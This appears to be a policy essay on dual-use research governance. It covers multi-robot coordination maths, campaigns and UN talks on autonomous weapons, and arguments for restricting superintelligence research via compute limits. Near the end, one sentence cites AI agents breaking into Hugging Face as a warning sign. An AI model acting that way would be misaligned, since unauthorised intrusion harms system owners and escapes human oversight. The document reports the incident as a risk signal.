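The methods described so far assume the robots know where the tasks are. But often each robot sees only part of the situation and cannot tell the others everything. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots that are pushing a box and lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate.

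Researchers describe such problems with a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The model includes the robots, the possible states of the world, and the actions each robot can take. One table gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what all the robots do. Another gives the probability that each robot makes a particular observation. The robots share a single reward and act for a fixed number of steps. A solution gives each robot a policy, a rule that picks an action for every sequence of observations the robot might have made. The best solution has the highest expected total reward.

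The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the length of the mission. Suppose each robot can take one of two actions at each step and then makes one of two observations. In a three-step mission, a robot could face one situation at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, or seven in all. With two choices in each situation, the robot has 2^7 = 128 possible policies, and two robots have 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of policies. A five-step mission has about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs, and for a ten-step mission the number of pairs has 616 digits.

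Clever algorithms can skip most of these, but only up to a point. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more robots the problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A lone robot can summarize everything it has seen as a set of probabilities about the current state of the world, but a robot in a team must also allow for what the others have seen and what they will do as a result. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified some special cases that are much easier, but found that for the classes of problem they studied, letting the robots communicate did not reduce the worst-case difficulty.

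Researchers therefore settle for approximate solutions, which they can find with machine learning. They run a simulated team many times and adjust its policies, often neural networks, to earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-robot Task Allocation for Multi-object Transportation with Infeasible Tasks* (2024) applies this to robots that carry objects, some of which need several robots to lift. Other researchers put a neural network inside an ordinary auction. The field's methods range from simple arithmetic to trained models, and a rule against "AI coordination" could cover any part of that range.

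### What changes when the task is a target

The same quantities appear in a rescue, on a farm and in an attack.

| In the mathematics | Rescue | Farming | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a survivor | Spray a field | Strike a vehicle |
| Cost | Flying time | Flying time | Flying time |
| High values of φ | Where survivors are likely | Where pests are likely | Where enemy vehicles are likely |
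| Lost message | Two drones go to one survivor | A drone sprays a field twice | Two drones strike one vehicle |

The best assignment in the worked auction still totals 11, whichever column applies. A law against decentralised task allocation would therefore be clear but very broad, since it would stop the rescue work too. Limiting the law to allocation research "useful for weapons" would make it vague, because nearly every improvement is useful for weapons to some degree.

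A weapon does need capabilities that the auction doesn't supply, including target recognition. In the example, someone has already listed the tasks, but an autonomous weapon has to find its own targets and distinguish a tank from a tractor or a soldier from a farmer. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes special oversight for military systems that depend on machine learning for targeting or applying force. An auction with hand-written rules would not fall under that oversight on its own.

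But rescue drones also have to recognise people. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026), writing from inside a Dutch project called STEADFAST that develops drone swarms for both soldiers and first responders, warns that a system built for triage (deciding whom to help first) should not quietly become a targeting system. Data and categories can move between uses as easily as algorithms can. For instance, a system that maps floods might later be used to watch a border.

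An attack also needs a person who has the authority to fire and is answerable for the decision, whereas a rescue drone can usually fly over and look without anyone's permission. A paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019), a network of think tanks, found limits to human control over swarms because they operate as collectives. An officer who approves a mission for 50 drones does not approve each drone's next move. The coordination method does matter here, because a team that keeps working when it loses radio contact, as rescuers want, may be impossible to call off during an attack.

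Munitions are a separate branch of engineering, with explosives, fuses and safety mechanisms that coordination researchers don't work on. Munitions also make coordination mistakes far more serious. Sending two drones to the same survivor wastes some battery, but a second strike on the same vehicle may kill people who came to help.

Testing has to be stricter for the same reason, and it is also harder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may fail unexpectedly in the tropics. A contribution to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* adds that single robots in a swarm may be unpredictable even when the swarm as a whole is reliable, so testers have to decide whether to judge the individual robots or the swarm. Rescue systems also have serious problems. Longo cites an experiment in which software that estimated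 heart rates from a drone failed on a third of the recordings.

All this gives some support to banning the weapon and leaving the research alone, since much of what makes a weapon dangerous lies outside the coordination method. But coordination research could still do harm, because a military that already has the other parts may lack a good coordination method.

### Who pays for the research and who uses it

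Armed forces have paid for some of the field's basic work. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported Choi and colleagues through two awards. Brunet (2008) developed the auctions in master's-level work, *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, for "cooperative autonomous search and track missions", which have an obvious military use. Cortés and colleagues thanked the US Army Research Office, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force, along with the civilian National Science Foundation. These examples don't show what share of the field depends on defence money.

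A military grant gives the funder some say over which problems get attention, but it does not make a method military, and both teams published their results for anyone to use. In an earlier paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues asked universities to treat military funding with the caution they already apply to industry funding, but did not ask them to refuse it.

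Civilian use lags behind the long lists of applications in the literature. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, mention search and rescue, warehouses and environmental monitoring. Warehouses run large fleets of robots, but usually under central control. Writing in 2024, Winfield, Swana and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment of a true swarm, meaning one with fully decentralised control, though research projects had demonstrated several (*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, 2025). Simmons-Edler and colleagues, however, list as already deployed a US military system, Hivemind, whose functions include coordinating drone swarms.

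Much of the civilian benefit of swarm research is still in the future, so it is uncertain how much a ban would sacrifice. But a ban that stopped university work and left military programmes alone would prevent the development of rescue teams while work on weapons continued.

### What robotics researchers say about dual use

The most direct recent discussion is *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), by the roboticist Righetti and the arms-control researcher Boulanin. They point out that Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight-control program. The Robot Operating System, free software intended for civilian robots, now has a military version. Righetti and Boulanin think swarming research gives malicious people more opportunities than research on surgical robots does. They also complain that robotics researchers get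 little guidance from their field on such risks, whereas biology's main preprint servers screen papers for dangerous material.

Even so, they think that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response". They want better teaching, routine risk assessment, limits on access to high-risk material, and red lines set by roboticists themselves. They worry less about theoretical papers than about tested software, because theory takes far more work to misuse. If they are right, controlling a few finished software packages could prevent more harm than banning a whole research direction, and would hinder science less.

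Their scheme is still a restriction. Mainstream journals and conferences would reject work in the worst risk category, and a vague category could also discourage researchers from doing related work. But the penalty would be a rejected paper instead of a prison sentence, so it should deter fewer researchers.

Winfield and colleagues start from the application. Before anyone designs a swarm, a group that might include residents, lawyers and regulators would ask, "is this an ethical use of a robot swarm?" and could reject the idea outright. The question makes sense for each of their worked cases, which are couriers, firefighting, pollution detection and cancer prevention. It has no clear answer when a researcher has found a better auction method but has no particular use in mind, as is true of much of the research in this field.

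Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the main threat to research comes from the weapons themselves. They argue that as AI becomes more valuable to armies, governments will be tempted to block publications and restrict researchers' travel, and university laboratories may drift into classified work. They therefore think rules for military AI would protect civilian science. Righetti and Boulanin worry more about badly designed rules, and urge roboticists to act before states impose "potentially counterproductive" ones that harm open science. Both fears could prove right, since a government alarmed by drone swarms could restrict researchers for military reasons and also write bad rules. But both papers rely on argument and offer no data on researchers who changed their plans.

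### Whether proposed bans deter multi-robot researchers

No survey appears to have asked multi-robot researchers whether a proposed ban has changed what they study, so claims about a chilling effect in this field rest on argument rather than measurement.

The nearest evidence concerns machine-learning researchers in general. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 58% of the roughly 300 people asked strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and another 16% somewhat opposed it. These answers reflect moral views about weapons work and don't measure fear of the law. They suggest that a chill from a ban would be harder to measure, because some scientists may leave swarm research to avoid helping build weapons, and would do so even if no legislature had discussed a ban.

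Defence funding could also hide a chilling effect. If military agencies spend more on swarm research while a ban is under discussion, the number of papers may rise even though some university groups have quit. A useful study would have to ask researchers which projects they dropped and why, and compare their answers with those of roboticists in a field that no ban threatens, such as surgical robotics. It would also have to separate civilian from military grants.

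## The view that autonomous weapons should be banned and research left alone

Many AI and robotics researchers want governments to ban autonomous weapons without restricting the research behind them. They have campaigned for this since 2015, and diplomats have spent years drafting rules for such weapons. This is the most detailed attempt so far to ban a use of AI without banning a research direction.

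### The 2015 letter

In July 2015 researchers published an open letter supporting a ban at the United Nations. Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, quotes its demand for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories mainly feared an arms race. They argued that if one major power developed such weapons, others would follow, until autonomous weapons became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, reported more than 1,500 signatures from the field on the day of publication. Eventually 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed.

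Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later defended SB 1047, was one of the letter's main authors. He told the magazine that its wording was deliberate and that signing it committed people only to supporting the ban. He said a signatory could even work on AI weapons, for example to defend a country against a larger invader, while arguing that every country should give them up. He added that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, because they don't kill anyone.

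Russell gave a longer list of exceptions in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. He was not trying to ban all military AI, since some of it, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial. He also did not object to remotely piloted drones or to defence research in general. He thinks scientists have some obligation to help the people who are willing to die to protect them.

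When Human Rights Watch asked Russell for his support in 2013, he suggested starting with a professional code for computer scientists, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." That rule would have governed research directly, and it would have been hard to apply. Russell compares the autonomy of a weapon to that of a chess program, which picks the moves after people write it and press "start". A general method for choosing moves might also choose targets, so a cautious reader could think the rule covered research on games. By 2015 Russell and his co-authors had proposed restricting the weapons instead.

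Other campaigners made the same distinction. In 2017 the roboticist Noel Sharkey said that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, was "not trying to stifle innovation in artificial intelligence and robotics". According to *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), he added that the campaign did not want to ban autonomous systems in civilian or military life. It wanted a person to decide which targets to attack and when to use force.

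The letter did not define "autonomous". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who helped to promote it, said the word was left undefined to give diplomats room to negotiate. He admitted that "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target without further guidance from the soldiers who launch them, already sound a lot like autonomous weapons. Unlike a petition, a treaty or criminal law is legally binding and needs a definition. The wording of that definition would determine whether research is spared as promised.

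### Which definitions would reach a laboratory

A university team might demonstrate its drones working together in two ways. In one demonstration, unarmed drones search a field for mannequins in uniform and hover over each one. In the other, at an army test range, the same drones carry explosives and strike the mannequins they find. The software could be almost identical in both.

According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the United States has told the UN that an autonomous weapon identifies, chooses and attacks its targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. The unarmed drones fall outside this definition because they use no lethal force. Critics complain that the definition is still too broad, since it might cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which armies have used for decades.

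Some negotiators have preferred a much narrower test. One influential definition covers a system only if it can expand its own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that this leaves out most weapons that armies use now or will have soon. A ban based on this definition would pose very little risk to university research, but it would stop hardly any weapons.

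A group of government experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has tried to write a definition of autonomous weapons that all 128 of the treaty's member states can accept. In 2025 the group's members argued over whether to include the word "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a draft that covered weapons able to "select and engage" a target. Adding "identify" makes the definition narrower, because a weapon then has to perform three functions without human help instead of two. An army could argue that the definition didn't cover a weapon because an analyst had identified its targets beforehand.

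The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons that work together with other technology as a single system. The system must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it with no human operator stepping in.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a definition based on how a system behaves. A military system would need extra oversight if it met both of these conditions:

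- It cannot work without machine learning, and the learning brings risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar places.
- At least one capability that depends on machine learning helps to decide, or advises on, the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy. A person may or may not supervise it.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1980s, circles until it detects a radar and then crashes into it. It follows simple tracking rules, so it would probably not meet the first condition. A language model that recommends targets to an officer could meet both, even though the officer gives the order. The UN draft would include the Harpy and exclude the language model, because its definition depends on whether a human intervenes, regardless of whether the system learns.

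| Definition | Unarmed drones find mannequins | Armed drones choose and strike mannequins |
|---|---|---|
| US wording at the UN | Not covered | Covered |
| Abilities that grow beyond human expectations | Not covered | Rarely covered |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Not covered | Covered |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Covered only if part of a military system that advises on force | Covered if the targeting needs machine learning |

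None of these definitions covers a civilian demonstration with no weapon or a published algorithm by itself. Judging only by the wording, the campaigners are right that a weapons ban can leave research alone.

Some peaceful machines are harder to classify. Suppose a university builds a robot that finds landmines and blows them up with small charges, without asking an operator each time. Under the December draft, a weapon still counts if it is used only to destroy objects. The robot's peaceful purpose may not exempt it either. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group explained in September 2026 that the definition depended on what a system "is capable of doing", and that the group had considered and rejected wording about its design purpose or primary function. The university's lawyers would have to argue that the charge is not a "weapon" or that the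 mine is not a "target". They might well succeed, but a cautious engineer could avoid the problem by having an operator press a button to set off each charge.

A system could meet the definition and still be legal. The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for instance because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It also directs states not to manufacture or acquire such weapons, except in the small numbers they need for training and for developing countermeasures. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under conditions, such as limits on where and for how long they operate. The mine-clearing robot would probably be lawful even if it counted as a weapon.

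The draft does affect weapons engineers, who would have to take its prohibitions into account when designing weapons. During the "study, development, acquisition, or adoption" of a weapon, states should check whether international law would forbid it. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission through machine learning during an operation. A university group with an army contract for such a weapon would have to meet that requirement in its design, but a group studying the same kind of learning for delivery robots would not.

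Treaties bind governments, so they affect scientists through national law. The draft treaty would require each state to prevent and suppress violations by people under its jurisdiction. A parliament could do this by creating a narrow offence or a much wider one, so even a well-drafted treaty only partly protects researchers.

### The KAIST boycott

In 2018 AI researchers tried to stop a weapons project without relying on a law. According to Hsu, the Korea Times reported in late February that KAIST, a public research university in South Korea, had joined the defence company Hanwha Systems to develop AI for weapons. The newspaper mentioned an "AI-based missile", unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, and said autonomous weapons could seek and eliminate targets without human control.

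Walsh and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to the president of KAIST. As far as Russell knew, neither got an answer. Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed an open letter saying they would refuse to collaborate with "any part of KAIST" until the president assured them that the new centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

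The university's president, Sung-chul Shin, responded in early April that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons system and killer robots". The researchers then called off the boycott, which had barely begun.

Hsu's article doesn't show that the threat "terminated" the project, as its headline claims. Russell said that the president's statement was the best the group could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself", which suggests that the contract with Hanwha continued. Nobody inspected the centre, and many signatories said they would need to keep watching it. The outcome would look the same from outside whether the president gave up a weapons programme under pressure or denied a plan that the university never had.

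The boycott still showed that researchers can act much faster than diplomats. The researchers obtained a public promise within weeks, whereas the UN had been discussing the subject for four years. They did not need an exact definition, because they were asking about one project at one institution, whose president could explain what the centre would do.

The boycott was a crude method, however, because a KAIST chemist with no connection to the centre would have lost foreign partners too, and the signatories relied on a newspaper report and an unanswered letter. A court would normally need better evidence and would punish only those responsible. Russell said he usually had misgivings about boycotts but found this one appropriate because AI researchers broadly agreed about autonomous weapons.

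Informal pressure can also chill research. Hsu expected that many universities would "think twice" about similar projects. If they avoided only autonomous weapons, the boycott worked as intended. But a university that feared bad publicity might also refuse a defence grant for rescue drones, and no official could tell it in advance whether foreign colleagues would object. Hsu gives no example of a university that did this. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, thought boycotts worthwhile even when they fail, because they teach people about the ethics of AI.

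### How the weapons could harm open research

Supporters of weapons rules also have an argument for people who care mainly about scientific freedom, which is that autonomous weapons could lead militaries to restrict AI research. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, by Simmons-Edler, Badman and their co-authors, argues that these restrictions would come about because AI experts, data and advanced chips would decide future wars. A country with more of these resources would try to keep them from its rivals, for example by restricting exports and dividing up knowledge so that few people see the whole. The paper warns that states could come to treat AI resources as they have treated oil.

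They reach this conclusion even while assuming that autonomous weapons meet basic standards of military ethics and kill no more civilians than ordinary forces do. In their view, wars could still become more frequent, because leaders who lose machines instead of soldiers face less opposition at home. The pressure on science would grow as the weapons improved. They also fear a public backlash, in which people horrified by the weapons demand limits on AI research in general.

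In their later paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues give another reason to expect badly aimed restrictions. Officials who don't know how much a civilian advance matters for security may restrict too much, to be safe. The researchers expect governments, which already control exports of AI hardware, to control software and algorithms next. Under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, civilian property can also become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Nobody has settled how this applies to a university computing centre whose models an army uses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to clarify the rule, and they warn that individual researchers could also become targets.

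If the argument is right, a successful weapons ban might reduce the total amount of restricted research, but perhaps only slightly, because states have other reasons to guard AI. Armies also want it for intelligence, cyber operations and planning, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave legal. A government that expects AI to decide a war by breaking codes has the same motive for secrecy as one that expects it to fly drones.

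The papers don't propose a general ban on autonomous weapons. The 2024 paper said it would be best if no country developed them, but that the time for a full ban seemed to be passing. The 2025 paper recommended prohibiting AI that makes nuclear launch decisions and "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers. For most other systems, it recommended shared testing standards, which a voluntary group of countries would keep up to date. The papers also recommended that universities disclose military funding and assign students to classified work only if they opt in.

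The definition covers many systems that only advise a commander. That breadth would be alarming in a criminal law, which could send people to prison. It matters less here because the definition only triggers more testing, which takes developers time and money.

The 2024 paper advises governments to leave basic AI research alone but to regulate "explicit" research on autonomous weapons, along with datasets related to the military. A rule on datasets could affect civilians. For example, a group that documents war crimes might train software to recognise tanks in satellite images, and a weapons designer could use the same labelled images. The group would need an exemption, or at least a quick answer from a regulator.

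### A veto over military use

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a way to separate research from its military use inside universities. They think ethics statements fail because the people who write them have no power to stop anything. They would therefore give a committee a binding veto when it finds a credible risk of militarisation, abusive surveillance or a breach of international law. The committee would include people from communities the technology could harm, and there would be an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation.

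The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, "not inquiry or publication". The paper compares the veto to nuclear controls, which restrict the enrichment of uranium but leave uranium chemistry alone. A university could write the veto into its licences. For example, it might license face-recognition software on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance of minorities, require yearly reports and keep the right to audit the customer.

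The authors support the idea with a small mathematical model. Suppose n people or offices handle a project in turn, and each coordinates properly with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n.

With the authors' default values of six actors and α = 0.95, ρ is about 13%. With a veto, they set it to 100% by assumption. The model illustrates how responsibility gets lost in a long chain, but it provides no evidence that a real committee would solve the problem, and the authors call for studies of actual veto decisions.

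A veto that leaves publication alone can control finished software fairly well, but it gives hardly any control over ideas. A licence can bind a company that needs the university's code or trained model. If the method is in a public paper, though, a military engineer can read it and write new code without asking anyone. Any army can do the same with the multi-robot auctions that the US Air Force paid for.

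This may explain why the authors do not keep to their own limit. They suggest that institutions could delay publication while they assess the risks. Their sample condition for a government grant goes further, requiring committee review of all funded research "involving autonomous systems" before publication, licensing or a commercial partnership. A laboratory that studies warehouse robots would have to submit every paper from the grant, even though the proposal is meant to control military use. The authors presumably expect the committee to approve most papers quickly, but a doctoral student with a conference deadline would still have to wait for its decision.

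### Why some people oppose a ban

At the UN, the American and British delegations have generally argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians. A machine may identify targets faster and more accurately than a tired or frightened soldier. If so, engineers ought to make the weapons comply better with the laws of war, and a ban would remove the main reason to fund that work even if the research stayed legal.

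Walsh acknowledged to Communications of the ACM that better target recognition could prevent disasters like the one in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. But he wanted people to make the final decision to fire. Keeping people in that role would preserve much of the benefit if they have time to decide. Defenders of current US policy reply that no human can follow every move of a swarm or react quickly enough to some attacks. They prefer "appropriate human judgment", which commanders can exercise through testing, training and design without approving each strike.

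In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell answers that accuracy per strike is the wrong measure, because armies may use autonomous weapons more often and in less clear situations than piloted drones. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes with piloted drones and kills 20 civilians. Autonomous weapons that are twice as accurate would kill 10 in the same number of strikes. But if they are so cheap and safe for the attacker that the army makes 300 strikes, they would kill 30. Both sides could agree on accuracy and still disagree about the ban because they expect different numbers of attacks. Laboratory research can measure accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how often governments will choose to fight.

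Russell fears deliberate mass killing more. A shipping container could hold a million small quadcopters, each carrying three grams of explosive, and no human would need to supervise them individually. More accurate recognition increases the danger because an attacker could use it to pick out members of an ethnic group. Research that helps one army use a weapon more lawfully could therefore also make the weapon more useful to another army planning a massacre.

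Other opponents think any ban would be unworkable. The parts are cheap and civilian, and Russell says all the component technologies existed by 2015. Some munitions can attack either on a person's command or on their own. An inspector who examined one in a warehouse might find nothing illegal, because the difference is in the software. In a 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler, Badman and their co-authors consider the worldwide spread of these weapons inevitable, and call restrictions on AI hardware and software to prevent it "futile".

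Supporters reply that a ban can work without stopping every violation. Walsh points to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which he says no arms company now sells. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, says that although some countries cheated on the treaty against biological weapons, the stigma it created is why almost all biotechnology funding is civilian. The stigma probably helped, but biotechnology also has a huge civilian market in medicine, which would attract money anyway.

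If a treaty proved hard to enforce, governments might try to control the software or the research instead. A physical limit on the weapons would reduce that temptation. Russell describes a compromise that supporters and opponents of a ban discussed at Tegmark's house in 2019. It would ban autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out swarms of tiny antipersonnel drones but let the major powers keep autonomous tanks and submarines. The idea resembles the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams.

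Such a rule would cause scientists little trouble, because an inspector could apply it by weighing the weapon and no algorithm could violate it by itself. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing but far from ideal. It would in effect allow machines to decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing to make smaller weapons. A rule that protects researchers most clearly might therefore sacrifice much of what the campaigners want.

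### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Members of the weapons convention have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the experts' draft. The experts adopted their final report, which includes a definition of the weapons, on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch was more hopeful, calling the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

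Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate put on record the country's interpretation that nothing in the report should affect the ability of states "to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities", or require them to share source code or training data. This is one of the few explicit references to research in the talks, but it gives scientists little protection because it is one country's statement, concerns what states may do, and leaves "legitimate" undefined. A Turkish manufacturer with government ties makes the Kargu-2 attack drone, so the delegate may have had weapons development in mind at least as much as university science.

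States decided whether to negotiate a treaty at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers the weapons.

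The delegates instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the group had no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complaining that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

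The conference created no new legal duty for researchers. It also left open how governments would treat borderline cases such as the mine-clearing robot, since the definition may change again and no national law will implement it until states agree on an instrument. Countries that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere without the consensus rule, but the United States and Russia could refuse to join.

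## The case that some AI research has to stop

Governments can ban autonomous weapons without banning the algorithms behind them, because an algorithm cannot kill anyone until somebody puts it in an armed machine. Supporters of research bans think superintelligence is different because the trained model would itself be dangerous, and a good enough training method might let almost anyone with some computer chips build it.

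Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have made the most detailed case for stopping some AI research. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and propose it only because they expect a ban on superintelligence to fail without it.

### Why a limit on computing power would not last

A treaty that limited only training compute would not stop algorithmic progress (gains from better methods), so the best legal model would improve every year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amount developers commonly use.

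Suppose, as Scher and colleagues do, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. A model at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP today will need 10^24 / 3^t after t years, and it will escape monitoring, which starts at 10^22, when

3^t = 10^24 / 10^22 = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

By then anyone could train it in about a week on 16 H100 chips, few enough to stay outside a monitored facility. After another two and a half years of the same progress, one chip would be enough. Scher and colleagues worry that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and don't think it would be right to try.

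The draft treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP in the expectation that models of that size will be safe with current algorithms. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The table shows how long it would take before someone could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying within the treaty's limits.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough (legal, with approval) | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough (unmonitored) |
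|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

It isn't clear which row is right. The safety report gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers progress from test scores, and its central estimate is about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on subjective weights for different levels of capability. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI thinks almost all the evidence points to a fall of several times a year, possibly ten or more. A threefold fall is therefore a fairly cautious assumption, and the limits may fail sooner than the draft's figure implies.

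But all these estimates describe years in which companies could train models as large as they liked. The treaty would prevent that, which alone might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. In very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, whereas an earlier study had estimated 22,000 for the field. Most of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it a thousandfold at 10^25.

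If that is how progress works, researchers confined to small runs would struggle to learn which methods matter at large scale, and a compute limit would stay effective longer than the table suggests. This is probably the best technical reply to the case for a research ban, because governments could get much of the ban's benefit from the compute limit alone.

Scher and colleagues respond that average rates hide sudden jumps. By the estimate they use, the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of normal progress at once. If the compute needed fell steadily, governments would see the treaty weakening and could lower its limits in time, but a sudden drop might give them no warning.

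They also fear that some approach other than deep learning will succeed with far less compute, in which case the limits would hardly matter. The fear is reasonable, but it is hard to write a rule against methods nobody has found yet. The notes to the draft mention connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, as a field that governments might one day need to restrict. Neuroscientists do that work to understand the brain, and few would expect an AI treaty to affect them.

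### Why supporters would act before the danger is clear

A ban on using a technology assumes that the authorities can step in after someone has built it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this would be too late for AI. A frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The trained weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

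Algorithms are even harder to take back, because people can remember a published method without storing it on a computer. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Yet Barnett, who also works at MIRI, does not ask governments to restrict research now. The paper recommends that governments track AI chips, make developers report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. None of these measures would stop scientists from studying any topic. Someone could accept the whole argument about irreversible steps and still think a research ban is premature.

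It is hard to tell when a ban would stop being premature. Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges them not to wait for "another warning shot". But the same reasoning would have supported a ban in 2015, which would have prevented the transformer and everything built on it. Supporters therefore need evidence that the danger is closer now. They can point to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and to the speed at which AI is taking over AI research.

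### What the 2025 statement and ControlAI ask for

Most people who want to prohibit superintelligence have not endorsed anything as detailed as the MIRI draft. The Future of Life Institute's statement is one sentence long and would keep the prohibition in place until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The first signatories included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates, and the institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures. In a US poll that the institute released alongside the statement, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

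The sentence mentions neither algorithms nor computing power, and its signatories disagree about what it calls for. The scientist who wrote about it in Asia Times called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of what the prohibition could look like in practice. A signature is therefore weak evidence of support for restricting research. But if the argument about algorithms is right, signatories who want a lasting prohibition will have to either accept something like the MIRI restrictions or explain how the prohibition would last without them.

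ControlAI, a campaign group, distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, the techniques, equipment and other resources that are critical to building it. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. They would restrict precursors only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined, since precursors have many peaceful and military uses.

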